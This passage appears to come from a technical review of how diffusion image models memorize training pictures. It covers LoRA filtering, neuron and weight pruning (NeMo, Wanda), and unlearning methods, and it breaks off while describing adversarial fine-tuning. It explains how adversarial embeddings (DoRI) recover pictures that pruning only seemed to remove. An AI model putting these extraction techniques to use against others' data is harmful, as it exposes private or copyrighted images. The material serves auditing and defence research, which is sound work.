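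People also have a practical reason to keep using an old version. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face and Civitai host hundreds of thousands of LoRAs. Each works with a particular base model, so users who move to a cleaner version may have to give up the add-ons made for the old one.

### Auditing and repair by outsiders

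Publishing the weights also helps people who want to find or remove copies. Outsiders audited Stable Diffusion and Realistic Vision without asking the developers for permission. *The Null Is the Hard Part* found that generating two images per picture was enough to certify about as many pictures as the full test. Its method needs candidate training pictures, whereas cyclic denoising can look for copies in a model whose training data are secret. An artist could use FineXtract to gather evidence that someone had fine-tuned a model on their work. All these methods can also help an attacker, since confirming that a model reproduces a picture is a step towards extracting it.

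Outsiders can also repair a model. Yu and colleagues developed a filter for LoRAs that needs only the add-on and the public base model. It uses a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to split the add-on into simple parts:

ΔW = Σ σᵢ · uᵢ · vᵢᵀ

Each part responds to one input pattern vᵢ and produces one output pattern uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The program splits the base model's weights in the same way and keeps the K strongest input and output patterns, which together account for 85% of the total squared strength. It then computes

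score = (share of uᵢ within the base model's output patterns) × (share of vᵢ within its input patterns)

The shares are squared lengths between 0 and 1. A part with random patterns would score K²/(m · n) on average, and the stricter version of the filter removes every part that scores less than this. With m = n = 1,000 and K = 300, the limit is 0.09, so the filter keeps a part with shares of 0.5 and 0.5, which scores 0.25, and removes one with shares of 0.2 and 0.3, which scores 0.06. The idea is that useful fine-tuning mostly recombines patterns the base model already has, whereas memorizing a particular picture requires unusual ones.

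To test the filter, Yu and colleagues trained LoRAs on three collections of pictures, repeating 50 pictures 50 times each so that the models would copy them. Across Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, filtering lowered the average similarity to those pictures from between 0.74 and 0.93 to between 0.44 and 0.67. Prompt alignment improved in most cases. An average of 0.67 probably means that many images still scored above 0.7, so the filter reduced copying but didn't reliably stop it.

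The filter was also tested on 20 FLUX LoRAs from Civitai that imitated well-known characters, celebrities and styles. In all 20 cases, ten people judged it better than four other defences at suppressing the protected content. The training pictures were not available, so this test measured resemblance to a character or person and could not show whether the model still copied particular pictures.

Repairing a file does not stop people who have the original from using it. Yu and colleagues point out that a website that distributes LoRAs cannot control how people run them and usually does not know which pictures the LoRAs contain. But it could run a filter like this on every upload before anyone downloads the file.

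## Pruning the neurons that trigger copying

A developer who finds copied training images before publishing a model can try to remove them by editing the weights, which would leave users with no defence to switch off. In 2024 two groups proposed doing this without retraining the model, by pruning, which means setting selected weights to zero. *Finding NeMo* introduced NeMo, a method that searches for neurons in the layers that process the prompt. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) searched for individual weights in another part of the network.

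### How NeMo finds the neurons

Cross-attention turns each text vector e into a list of values, V, by multiplying it by a table of weights W. Each row of the table produces one number:

vᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · eⱼ

NeMo treats each row as a neuron. Switching off neuron i means setting vᵢ to zero, and a developer can make this permanent by setting every weight in row i to zero. Text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 numbers, so each neuron has 768 weights.

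The researchers chose the value layers after trying others. Switching off a whole key layer (K) also reduced copying, but the images often stopped matching the prompt. The keys pass through the softmax, where the effect of one neuron depends on all the others. Value layers in the second half of the network hardly affected copying, so NeMo searches only the seven in the first half and the middle.

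For each memorized prompt, the search works as follows:

1. **Score the memorization.** The program runs only the first denoising step, from ten different seeds, and subtracts the starting noise from each noise guess. It compares the results in pairs with SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two images are in brightness, contrast and structure. Memorized prompts give similar results from every seed. A score above 0.428 counts as memorized, because that is one standard deviation above the average for 50,000 ordinary captions.
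2. **Find abnormal neurons.** For each neuron, the program calculates z = (a − μ) / σ, where a is the neuron's average activation for this prompt, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over ordinary prompts. It switches off every neuron whose z is more than 5 away from zero.
3. **Widen the search if necessary.** If the memorization score is still above 0.428, the program lowers the limit on z by 0.25 and tries again. In each round it also adds the most active neurons in every layer, one more per layer each time, because some neurons vary so much on ordinary prompts that z never singles them out.
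4. **Restore what it can.** The program switches the neurons of one layer back on. If the score stays below 0.428, they stay on. After checking every layer, it does the same for each remaining neuron.

Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 0.2 on ordinary prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If a memorized prompt raises it to 0.5, z is 6 and the program switches the neuron off. If the score stays low when the program turns that neuron back on, switching it off was unnecessary, and the program leaves it on.

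The search computes no gradients and takes about 15 seconds for a verbatim prompt and 45 for a template prompt. Generating images afterwards takes no extra time.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

NeMo switched off a median of 4 neurons for verbatim prompts and 21 for template prompts. Without its last step, the medians would have been 26.5 and 674.5. Four neurons hold 3,072 of the model's roughly 890 million weights.

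For verbatim prompts, switching off the neurons that trigger copying lowered the median SSCD score against the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09, and the similarity between images from different seeds from 0.99 to 0.16. Prompt alignment barely changed, from 0.32 to 0.31. Switching off the same number of random neurons from the same layers left the SSCD score at 0.80, so the choice of neurons matters. Halving the activations of the copying neurons only lowered the score to 0.62.

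The researchers traced 28 verbatim prompts to a single neuron each, and two thirds of verbatim prompts to five neurons or fewer. Two neurons in the first value layer, one linked to pictures of people and the other to podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the verbatim prompts. Two neurons in the third layer were linked to template copies of iPhone cases. These are counts of prompts, and 28 prompts on Webster's list may not correspond to 28 different pictures.

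Switching off the final set of neurons is enough to stop the copying, but the small counts may leave out other neurons that take part in it. If switching off either of two neurons would stop the copying, the program restores one and keeps the other off.

Template prompts were harder. About 30% needed five or fewer neurons switched off, but roughly a third needed 50 or more. For a few prompts, mostly templates, NeMo found more than 100 neurons spread over many layers, and switching them off did not stop the copying. For the rest, similarity to the undefended image fell to 0.05, but as with the prompt defences, this score cannot show whether the layout has gone.

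The similarity scores come from tests in which the program switched off only the neurons it had found for the prompt being tested, but a published file must contain the edits for every prompt at once. The closest test of this measured image quality after the researchers switched off up to 750 of the neurons they had found and generated images from ordinary captions. Two standard measures of quality hardly changed, although 750 is about an eighth of the 5,760 neurons in those seven layers. The search found no neurons to switch off for 442 of 500 ordinary prompts. It found a median of 62 for the other 58, so a developer who ran it on many wrongly suspected prompts would remove many neurons for no benefit.

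### Pruning single weights with Wanda

Chavhan and colleagues adapted Wanda, a method that makes language models smaller by removing their least important weights. Their version instead removes the weights that matter most to memorized prompts.

They work on the feed-forward layers, which process each part of the image separately after attention has mixed in the prompt. If h is the list of numbers entering such a layer and W is its table of weights, the importance of one weight is

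score = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖hⱼ‖

where ‖hⱼ‖ is the overall size of the j-th input across a set of memorized prompts. A weight scores highly if it is large and its input is strongly active.

The program scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input. In each row, it takes the top 1% of weights and lists those that score higher with the memorized prompts than with an empty prompt. It repeats this for the first few denoising steps, combines the lists and sets all the listed weights to zero. For example, a weight of 0.5 scores 3 if its input has size 6 with the memorized prompts, and 2 if its input has size 4 with an empty prompt. The program prunes this weight if it is also in the top 1%.

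Chavhan and colleagues drew ten sets of ten prompts from Webster's list and pruned a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for each set. They tested each copy on the prompts outside its set. All ten copied less than the original. They copied about as little as the model did with Wen and colleagues' adjusted embeddings, and image quality on ordinary captions stayed close to the original's. The pruned weights were also largely the same across the ten copies, especially in the early and late layers. Chavhan and colleagues concluded that memorization occupies a compact region of the model, possibly a single one, and that ten prompts are enough to find it.

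The overlap could have other causes. A large weight gets a high score whatever the prompt, and comparison with an empty prompt cannot separate weights that respond to memorized captions from weights that respond to any caption. The test prompts were also not fully independent of the pruning set, since many of them lead to pictures that the set may already have covered.

Pruning was also tested against the extraction attack from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. The test used Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned on a small photograph collection in which 100 pictures appeared 50 times each. The attack flagged nine pictures before pruning, eight of which were copies, and none afterwards. The test was small, with only eight copies to remove, and the attack used prompts without access to the weights.

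The two methods change a similar number of weights. The feed-forward layers have about 50 million weights, so pruning 1% removes around half a million, while 750 NeMo neurons have 576,000 weights. Chavhan and colleagues make one edit for all prompts, whereas NeMo searches separately for each prompt. Both need a list of memorized prompts, so neither can remove a memorized picture that nobody has discovered.

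### A few attention heads

*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* located copying in a larger unit, the attention head. Its score for each head compares the attention weights with the prompt, A, and without it, A₀:

score = 1 − cosine similarity of A and A₀

It selects the three highest-scoring heads in each of the first four cross-attention layers. Then it works on each selected head's output, which is H with the prompt and H₀ without it. The difference R = H − H₀ is the direction in which the prompt pushes the output, and the program removes everything in H that points that way:

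H′ = H − (⟨H, R⟩ / ‖R‖²) · R

If H₀ is (1, 1) and H is (4, 1), then R is (3, 0) and H′ is (0, 1). Undoing the prompt's effect would give (1, 1), so the correction goes further than that at full strength. A setting between 0 and 1 can weaken the correction.

On Webster's 500 prompts, the correction lowered average similarity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.51 to 0.16, and alignment from 0.30 to 0.26. On version 2.0, similarity fell from 0.63 to 0.27 and alignment from 0.29 to 0.27. Setting the selected heads to zero stopped as much copying but lowered alignment by another 0.01. On ordinary prompts, the correction barely changed alignment or image quality.

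None of this changes the weights. R depends on the prompt and on the partly formed image, so no fixed set of weights could reproduce the correction. A developer could permanently switch off a few heads, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 has only eight per layer, and losing three would probably make ordinary images worse.

Each neuron in a value layer belongs to one head. The selected heads contained 61% of the neurons NeMo had found, and 77% of those in the first four layers. Three heads out of eight would contain 37.5% by chance. This is good evidence that the two searches found some of the same parts of the model, although the overlap was only partial.

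Other results suggest that copying is less concentrated than the title implies. When the researchers left the first four layers alone and corrected the other twelve, the average similarity still fell to 0.22, although alignment dropped to 0.19. *You Don't Need All That Attention* reports that weakening only some of the heads in the relevant layers left the score for verbatim prompts at about 0.3 or higher, while weakening all of them lowered it to about 0.1. For template prompts, the number of heads weakened made little difference. Its researchers ranked heads by how sharply they focus on a trigger word, so they may have picked different ones.

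### Copied foregrounds that survive pruning

SSCD compares whole images, so its score can be low after pruning even if the model still copies an object into a new setting. Di, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, detected such partial copies with a method called FB-Mem. A segmentation network splits the generated image and the training picture into foreground and background. FB-Mem then compares the whole images, the two foregrounds and the two backgrounds, using a multi-scale version of SSIM. It records a verbatim copy if the whole images match, and a foreground or background copy if only that part matches.

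They generated five images for each of Webster's 500 prompts and compared each image with all 498 training pictures they could still retrieve. They repeated this with NeMo, with Wanda and with a model that Wen and colleagues had repaired by fine-tuning. Most methods removed more than 90% of the verbatim copies and most of the background copies, but foreground copies persisted. The foreground is often the part that matters legally, since it is more likely than a plain backdrop to contain an artwork or a recognizable product.

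Di and colleagues also noticed that one prompt could reproduce several training pictures. When they generated 20 images per prompt, the images from some prompts matched as many as 17 different pictures. This largely continued after each repair. NeMo searches for the neurons behind whatever a prompt produces at the first step, so it can easily miss the neurons behind a picture that appears only with some seeds.

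The paper's own version, NeMo-C, sorts the 500 prompts into 12 groups with similar meanings. For each prompt, it switches off every neuron that NeMo found for any prompt in the same group. The table compares the methods. The repair score gives 2 points when a verbatim copy becomes a new image and 0.5 when a foreground copy remains, and it deducts points for new copies. A vision-language model rated the image quality.

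| Method | Average repair score | Image quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.02 |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.67 | 3.41 |
| NeMo | 0.74 | 3.63 |
| Wanda | 0.79 | 3.55 |
| NeMo-C | 0.83 | 3.52 |

NeMo-C repaired slightly more than the others, but some of its images were still verbatim copies. Quality fell with every method, whereas *Finding NeMo* measured no loss on ordinary captions. This test used memorized prompts, for which the undefended model often returns a finished photograph or a professional design, and a new image will often look worse.

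The finding about foregrounds depends on how well FB-Mem recognizes partial copies. On 1,500 images the researchers labelled by hand, SSCD distinguished template copies from uncopied images better than FB-Mem did (AUC 0.992 against 0.962). The researchers preferred FB-Mem partly because it was much faster and coped better with small differences in near-identical images. Masking may also create false matches. If the program fills the hidden area with black, two small foregrounds will look alike because most of both images is black. It is credible that some copied foregrounds persist, but their exact number is uncertain.

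### The locality assumption

All these methods assume that a memorized image depends on a small set of weights, neurons or heads that a search can find. Kowalczuk and colleagues call this the locality assumption. If it is correct, disabling that set stops the model from reproducing the image and leaves the rest of the model intact.

The best evidence that specific neurons trigger copying is that the choice of target matters so much. Switching off a few selected neurons stops a copy, while switching off random ones does nothing, and the heads with the lowest scores can be weakened without any effect. However, the searches find their targets in different places, NeMo in the value layers of cross-attention and Chavhan and colleagues in the feed-forward layers. *Finding NeMo* reports that switching off many neurons in the convolutional and fully connected layers did not stop the copying, although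 Chavhan and colleagues stopped it by pruning carefully chosen weights in some fully connected layers. Kowalczuk and colleagues also compared NeMo with Wanda, the method Chavhan and colleagues used, at seven matching points in the network. NeMo selected no neurons at three of them, while Wanda selected weights at all seven.

Both groups could be right if copying takes several steps and blocking any one of them stops it. The experiments would then show which parts of the model a prompt needs to produce the picture, but not where the model stores the picture. *Finding NeMo* describes the neurons it identifies as triggering the copy, which other parts of the network carry out. Zeroing those neurons would cut the connection between the caption and the picture but leave the picture's other traces in the weights.

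*Finding NeMo* calls pruning a permanent repair and argues that providers could release pruned models without further safeguards. Its tests support this only for people who type the known captions. Anyone with the weights can also give the network an embedding that no caption produces. Kowalczuk and colleagues used adversarial embeddings to recover most of the images that NeMo and Wanda had seemed to remove.

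## Recovering pruned images: the DoRI experiments

The two pruning methods, NeMo and Wanda, look for weights that respond to a memorized caption, and their developers judged them mainly by whether that caption still produced a copy. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested whether the pruned model still contained the image itself. They call the test DoRI, short for "Discovery of Retained Images", and presented it in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. The six researchers include all five who developed NeMo, so they were attacking their own method as well as Wanda.

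### Searching for an embedding

DoRI uses the ordinary training loss, but it leaves the pruned weights alone and adjusts the text embedding e until the network can guess the noise in one chosen picture x. The search works as follows:

1. Turn the picture's caption into the embedding e.
2. Draw random noise ε and a random step t, and mix the noise into x to get xₜ, exactly as in training.
3. Run the pruned network on xₜ and e, and compute the loss ‖ε − N(xₜ, t, e)‖².
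4. Calculate how the loss changes with each number in e, and move e a little in the direction that lowers it: e ← e − η · ∇ₑ loss.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after 50 rounds.

Each round uses a batch of eight versions of the picture with fresh noise, because an embedding fitted to a single noise pattern might reproduce the picture from only one seed. Wen and colleagues use the same kind of gradient for the opposite purpose, adjusting a prompt's embedding to move it away from the copy.

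The result is an adversarial embedding of 59,136 numbers. The researchers generated ten images from each embedding with new seeds and calculated the memorization rate. The table compares these results with those from the original captions. Similarity is the median, over all pictures, of the best SSCD score among the ten images.

| Model | Edit | Similarity, caption | Memorization rate, caption | Similarity, DoRI | Memorization rate, DoRI |
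|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 0.90 | 0.98 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | NeMo | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Wanda | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | None | 0.77 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | NeMo | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Wanda | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

On version 1.4, where the test covered 112 verbatim pictures, the search completely undid NeMo's pruning. One round brought back 73% of the pictures. With the settings used, the first round moves each number in the embedding by about 0.1, which shifts the whole embedding by roughly a tenth of its length. Wanda's pruning took longer to undo, and only 2% of the pictures came back after one round. The difference may come from where the two methods prune. NeMo prunes neurons that read the embedding directly, so a slightly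 different embedding can pass the same information through neighbouring neurons. Wanda prunes weights that act later, after the prompt has mixed with the image.

The test on version 2.0 was smaller, using only 32 pictures that the undefended model clearly copied. Most of these are probably template copies with a high score, because Webster's list for that version has only four verbatim cases. NeMo's usual settings did not stop the copying, so the researchers made it prune more neurons. The pictures that the search recovered after NeMo were closer to the originals than the copies that the unpruned model made from the captions (0.87 against 0.77), so the search can do more than restore the copying that NeMo blocked.

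The researchers also searched for text prompts that would bring the pictures back. They used UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack others had designed to revive concepts a model was supposed to have forgotten, together with a method that swaps words one at a time to reduce the same loss. None of the resulting prompts produced a memorized picture after pruning. Other prompts may still work, since a word cannot change by a small amount, which makes searching over words much harder than searching over numbers. But the result suggests that the pruned models resist attackers who can only enter text prompts.

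### Forcing pictures out of a model

One objection to the test is that someone who can freely adjust 59,136 numbers may be able to make the model draw any image, memorized or not. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that this is true. They ran the search for 1,000 rounds on each of 100 photographs from COCO, a public collection of captioned pictures, and every photograph scored above 0.7. A picture in compressed form has only 16,384 numbers, so the embedding has more than enough room to describe it.

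How quickly the search succeeds therefore matters, because a recovered copy proves nothing by itself. The table gives the share of pictures recovered from version 1.4 after different numbers of rounds. The last column gives the results of a control search for training pictures that the unpruned model had not memorized.

| Rounds | After NeMo | After Wanda | Not memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
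| 10 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| 150 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

At 50 rounds, these runs give slightly different figures from the main test, which found 0.72 for Wanda and 0.00 for the control. The model needed about 500 rounds to reliably reproduce pictures it had not memorized. The researchers chose 50 as their limit because it separates the two groups well. The comparison is somewhat biased against their conclusion, because the control used the intact model, which should draw a given picture more easily than a pruned model would.

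A stricter control used images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated from ordinary captions. Although the model could produce these images, the search needed about 200 rounds to recover them reliably, compared with about ten for verbatim memorized images in the unpruned model.

Embedding length also distinguishes memorized from non-memorized pictures. Embeddings of 400,000 real captions all had a length close to 250, and even words chosen to minimize or maximize the length only brought it to 220 or 280. Embeddings that reproduced non-memorized pictures were much longer than the ones the search started from, while those that reproduced memorized pictures hardly grew. Capping the length at 280 raised the number of rounds needed for non-memorized pictures from 500 to 2,000, and a cap of 220 raised it to 10,000. Memorized pictures still came back after 50 rounds, even from a pruned model. Arbitrary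 pictures could still be forced out under every cap, but the strictest one widened the gap in rounds from about tenfold to two-hundredfold.

This evidence is convincing for NeMo. It is slightly less so for Wanda, where the pictures come back more slowly, although 73% against 2% is still a very large difference. It is weakest for Wanda on version 2.0, where the median similarity barely reached the threshold. The researchers ran their controls on version 1.4, so we can't tell how often a non-memorized picture would have passed on version 2.0.

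Template copies are harder to judge because, after 50 rounds, their median similarity was 0.55 with NeMo and 0.51 with Wanda, close to the 0.48 for non-memorized pictures. The researchers therefore compared foregrounds and backgrounds separately, as Di and colleagues had done, but with SSCD scores. The share of pictures whose foreground scored above 0.7 rose from zero to 35% after NeMo and from zero to 24% after Wanda, compared with 7% for the control. So some copied foregrounds survive pruning. The rates are low partly because the 388 "template" prompts include many for which nobody had found a copy.

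### Pruning more weights

If pruning 1% of the weights leaves most pictures recoverable, a developer could prune more. The researchers tried this with Wanda on version 1.4. The table shows the memorization rate under DoRI and the FID, a standard measure of image quality that compares a large set of generated images with real photographs. A lower FID is better, and the unpruned model scored 14.4.

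| Weights pruned | Memorization rate, DoRI | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.73 | 16.9 |
| 2% | 0.54 | 18.2 |
| 3% | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| 4% | 0.17 | 23.1 |
| 5% | 0.08 | 25.5 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 37.3 |

Pruning 10% of the weights defeated the search but made the model much worse at generating images, especially of subjects related to the memorized pictures. The researchers had a language model paraphrase the memorized captions. The prompt for the Ann Graham Lotz portrait, for example, became "A Life of Radiant Faith with Ann Graham Lotz". On these paraphrased prompts, alignment fell from 0.37 to 0.33, a large drop on this scale, and the images looked very different from those the model had generated before pruning. The model uses some of the same weights for a memorized portrait of a woman as for women in general, so pruning enough of them to remove the portrait also harms other pictures of women.

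It is also unclear how much of the low recovery rate reflects removal, because a badly damaged model may be unable to draw any particular picture accurately. In the 10% model, the search reached a median similarity of only 0.40 to the memorized pictures. In the intact model, the same search reached 0.48 even for pictures the model had never memorized.

Other ways of making Wanda stricter helped less. Collecting weights from all 50 denoising steps instead of the first ten lowered the rate under DoRI only from 0.73 to 0.59. Choosing the weights separately for each caption lowered it to 0.46, but publishing such a model would require combining the selections for all 500 captions, which removes so many weights that overall quality suffers. With weights chosen from only ten prompts, which Chavhan and colleagues had considered enough, the original captions almost never produced a copy, but DoRI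 still recovered 71% of the pictures.

Repeating NeMo did not prevent recovery of the pictures. The researchers pruned the neurons that NeMo found, searched for new adversarial embeddings, ran NeMo on those, and pruned again, for five rounds. The memorization rate with the original captions fell from 0.18 to zero, but each new search still recovered at least 99% of the pictures. In some cases NeMo could no longer detect the copying, even though the new embedding clearly produced the picture.

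### Evidence against locality

Both pruning methods depend on the locality assumption. Kowalczuk and colleagues looked for signs of locality in the embeddings, the activations, and the weights that the two methods choose.

The researchers searched for embeddings that reproduce one memorized picture, starting from 100 different sets of random numbers instead of its caption. After 50 rounds, all 100 embeddings reproduced the picture with scores clearly above 0.7. The final embeddings were further apart than their random starting points and did not cluster around the caption. Starting from 100 unrelated captions gave the same result. Random starts also worked on the pruned models, recovering 99% of the verbatim pictures after NeMo and 78% after Wanda, about as many as starting from the caption. A developer therefore can't protect a picture by blocking embeddings close to its caption, because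 there seems to be a trigger near almost any starting point.

This shows that the triggers are not local, but the picture could still be stored in a small part of the network, since many different inputs could activate the same weights. To test this, the researchers gave the network the same starting noise with each of the 100 embeddings for that one picture, and measured the average squared distance between the activations in a layer at the first denoising step. They then did the same with the captions of 100 different memorized pictures. If a picture were stored in one place, its 100 triggers should produce more similar activations than the 100 captions. In the layers that NeMo and Wanda prune, the distances were about the same for both groups, though slightly smaller for the single picture in Wanda's layers.

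That result is less independent than it looks, because the layers NeMo searches compute their output directly from the text embedding, with no input from the image. Embeddings that are far apart will therefore usually give outputs that are far apart in those layers, whatever image they produce. The distance also counts every neuron equally, so a few decisive neurons could behave the same way for all 100 triggers while thousands of others differ.

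The researchers then compared the rest of the network and again found large distances between triggers for the same picture. But in layers that work directly on the image, the distances between triggers for different pictures were clearly larger, and the gap widened in deeper layers. The researchers regard this as expected because the network is generating different images, but some degree of locality would produce the same pattern.

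The comparison of weights is the most relevant to pruning. The researchers ran each method on each of the 100 embeddings and measured the overlap between the selected weights, dividing the number that two selections share by the number that appear in either. If NeMo selected neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 for one trigger and neurons 3, 4, 5 and 6 for another, the overlap would be 2/6, or 0.33.

For Wanda, the agreement was below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's was above 0.8 in every layer except the first, where it was about 0.6. This is partly an artefact, because NeMo selects nothing in three of the seven layers and two empty selections count as perfect agreement. In the first layer, where NeMo makes most of its selections, it often selected different neurons for different triggers. More tellingly, selections for the same picture overlapped about as much as selections for different memorized pictures.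 If a method tracked where a picture was stored, its selections for that picture should overlap more.

The finding is another reason to doubt that the weights Chavhan and colleagues pruned form a shared region for memorized pictures. If the overlap is no higher for a single picture, the shared weights may have more to do with how the network handles strong prompts in general.

These experiments are good evidence that NeMo and Wanda do not find the place where a picture is stored. They are weaker evidence that no such place exists. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, give a reason to think that memory could be partly local. They analysed a very small denoising network with one hidden layer:

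f(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁ᵀx)

If the layer has at least as many units as there are training pictures, and the pictures are different enough, training can give each picture its own column of weights, which is a scaled copy of the picture. A noisy version of that picture then strongly activates one unit and hardly affects the others. With many varied pictures, the columns instead capture what similar pictures have in common, and several units respond together. A dataset with some duplicated pictures can produce both kinds of column, with a separate column for each duplicated picture. Where a picture has its own column, deleting that column would delete the picture.

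Stable Diffusion is far more complicated, but Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in version 1.4. When they gave it slightly noisy versions of memorized pictures, a few neurons responded very strongly, whereas responses to other pictures were more even. Using only this difference, without the captions, they identified 96% of memorized pictures with 1% false alarms.

The two sets of results can both be right, because they come from different stages of generation. Kowalczuk and colleagues measured activations at the first step, when the image is pure noise, while Zhang and colleagues measured them on an almost finished picture. Different triggers could start the network off in different ways and still lead it to the same few neurons later on. Kowalczuk and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues' result to explain why triggers are so common, since an embedding only has to steer the model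 towards that internal state. Zhang and colleagues used those neurons' strong responses to detect memorized pictures and did not try to remove them, so it is unclear whether switching off the neurons would erase a picture or just block one more route to it. In the title of the DoRI paper's first version, from July 2025, Kowalczuk and colleagues more cautiously called memorization "Less Local Than Assumed". They later changed this to "Is Not Local", which goes further than these experiments can support.

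### Blocking a route and removing an image

After pruning with Wanda, none of the 112 captions reproduced its picture, and a search for other written prompts that would do so also failed. The researchers accept that pruning is a useful first layer of protection. It may be most of what the operator of a hosted model needs, since users can only type prompts. But pruning only stops the caption from producing the picture, which can still be recovered in other ways.

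Removing a picture is a stricter goal, because the weights must make that picture no easier to produce than one the model never memorized. DoRI gives a rough check by comparing how many rounds the search needs for the two kinds of picture. By that standard, a model still contains most of its memorized pictures after Wanda prunes 1% of its weights.

The DoRI test is more informative than retraining would be because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Other researchers have shown that a little further training can bring back material that a model had supposedly forgotten, but the training itself may put some of that material back. DoRI's embedding does carry some information about the picture, however, so the comparison with non-memorized pictures is essential.

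DoRI requires a copy of the picture being recovered, because every round compares the network's prediction with a noisy version of that picture. It therefore shows that a known picture is still encoded in the weights, but not that someone without the picture could find it. Someone who already has the picture gains little from making the model generate it again. Kowalczuk and colleagues describe DoRI as a tool for testing models and think misuse is very unlikely, because it requires full access to the weights and code. With open weights, everyone has that access, so the main obstacle to misuse is needing the picture in advance. Cyclic denoising can find memorized pictures without copies of them, but Sharma and Martiniani demonstrated it on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, so their results do not show whether it would also find pictures that pruning has hidden.

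People who already have the picture have the most reason to use DoRI. A photographer, or someone who had asked for their data to be erased under the GDPR (the European data protection law), could check whether a developer's repair had removed a picture. A fast recovery would be evidence that the model had trained on the picture, but a slow one would not show that it hadn't. The non-memorized pictures in the main control were also training pictures, and the model behaved as if it had not been trained on them.

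All of this evidence comes from two old models whose memorized captions were already known. To test whether pruning hides or removes pictures in a newer model, researchers would first have to find out which pictures it has memorized.

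## Removing memorized images by fine-tuning

Pruning stops a caption from producing its memorized picture, but the picture can still be recovered from the weights. A developer who knows which pictures a finished model has memorized can instead fine-tune it briefly to remove them before publishing it. Retraining a large model without those pictures costs too much, so researchers look for cheaper approximations.

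### Erasing a concept and erasing one picture

Most methods for making image models forget something remove concepts, such as nudity or a painter's style. A well-known one is ESD, which Rohit Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, N₀, and trains the new model to make this guess whenever the prompt names the concept c:

target = N₀(xₜ, t, ∅) − λ · [N₀(xₜ, t, c) − N₀(xₜ, t, ∅)]

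One 2023 method fine-tunes the model to apply classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed, so a prompt for the concept pushes the image away from it. Concept Ablation, also from 2023, trains the model to respond to an unwanted prompt as it would to a harmless one.

Erasing a whole concept removes too much when the target is a single photograph, because the model should still be able to draw the same kind of thing. Success is also easier to define for a single photograph, since the result should match a model retrained without it, whereas it is hard to say which training pictures a model should lose to forget a concept.

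Kowalczuk and colleagues nevertheless tried both methods on the 112 verbatim pictures from their DoRI tests of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained for 10 to 15 times as long as in the original papers, until the results stopped improving. For Concept Ablation, they had ChatGPT paraphrase each caption to get a harmless prompt, but for seven pictures every paraphrase still produced the copy.

Fine-tuning with ESD reduced the memorization rate on the original captions to 0.11, and Concept Ablation reduced it to 0.29. When the researchers searched for adversarial embeddings, the rate rose to 0.98 for ESD and 0.97 for Concept Ablation. They think the methods fail because the fine-tuning targets one prompt, or rewordings of it, while many unrelated embeddings can also trigger the image.

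### Data unlearning with SISS

*Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues, 2025) introduces SISS (Subtracted Importance Sampled Scores), a method for removing individual pictures. It combines two simpler methods. The first continues training on everything except the unwanted pictures, but the model forgets them very slowly. The second trains the model to increase its loss on the unwanted pictures, which soon ruins the model.

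Suppose a dataset has n pictures, k of them unwanted. The average loss on the pictures to keep is

L_keep = n/(n − k) · L_all − k/(n − k) · L_unwanted

With 128 pictures, 32 of them unwanted, the average loss on the 96 pictures to keep equals 4/3 of the average loss on all the pictures minus 1/3 of the average loss on the unwanted ones. SISS multiplies the second term by 1 + s to push the model harder away from the unwanted pictures. The program adjusts s so that this push stays about a tenth as strong as the ordinary training signal. SISS also uses one noisy image for both terms, which halves the number of network runs.

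The researchers could compare SISS with full retraining on a small model that learned handwritten digits and one image of a T-shirt, repeated to make up 1% of the training data. The model drew the T-shirt in 0.74% of its images. Retraining on the digits alone lowered this to 0.04%, and SISS lowered it to zero.

The experiment also measured how improbable the T-shirt was under each model. The score was 1.00 for the original model and 6.17 for one trained without the T-shirt. After extra training on digits, it was only 1.19, so that model still retained information about the T-shirt even though it had almost stopped generating it. SISS raised the score to 8.09, higher than for the model trained without the T-shirt, which could reveal that someone had removed the image.

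SISS was harder to apply to Stable Diffusion because it needs both copies and non-copies for a given prompt, and a strongly memorized prompt produces only copies. The researchers edited each prompt by hand until it produced some of each. For "Mothers influence on her young hippo", adding two apostrophes was enough. They then generated 128 images, sorted them into copies and other images, and ran SISS on the two groups. For nearly 90% of 45 prompts, the model produced no copies in 16 attempts and kept acceptable image quality.

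Kowalczuk and colleagues attacked SISS with DoRI and recovered 39% of the 112 pictures. That figure includes nine pictures SISS never ran on, because they could not find a prompt that produced both copies and other images. Without those nine, the rate would be about 34%. But the test was also easier than real use, because it removed one picture at a time, starting from the original model each time, while a published model would need every removal at once.

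### Training against the attack

Kowalczuk and colleagues built their own method around the attack that had defeated the others. They call it adversarial fine-tuning, and it works as follows:

1. For each memorized picture, generate several surrogate images from its caption while NeMo's pruning blocks the copy. These have similar content and style but different details.
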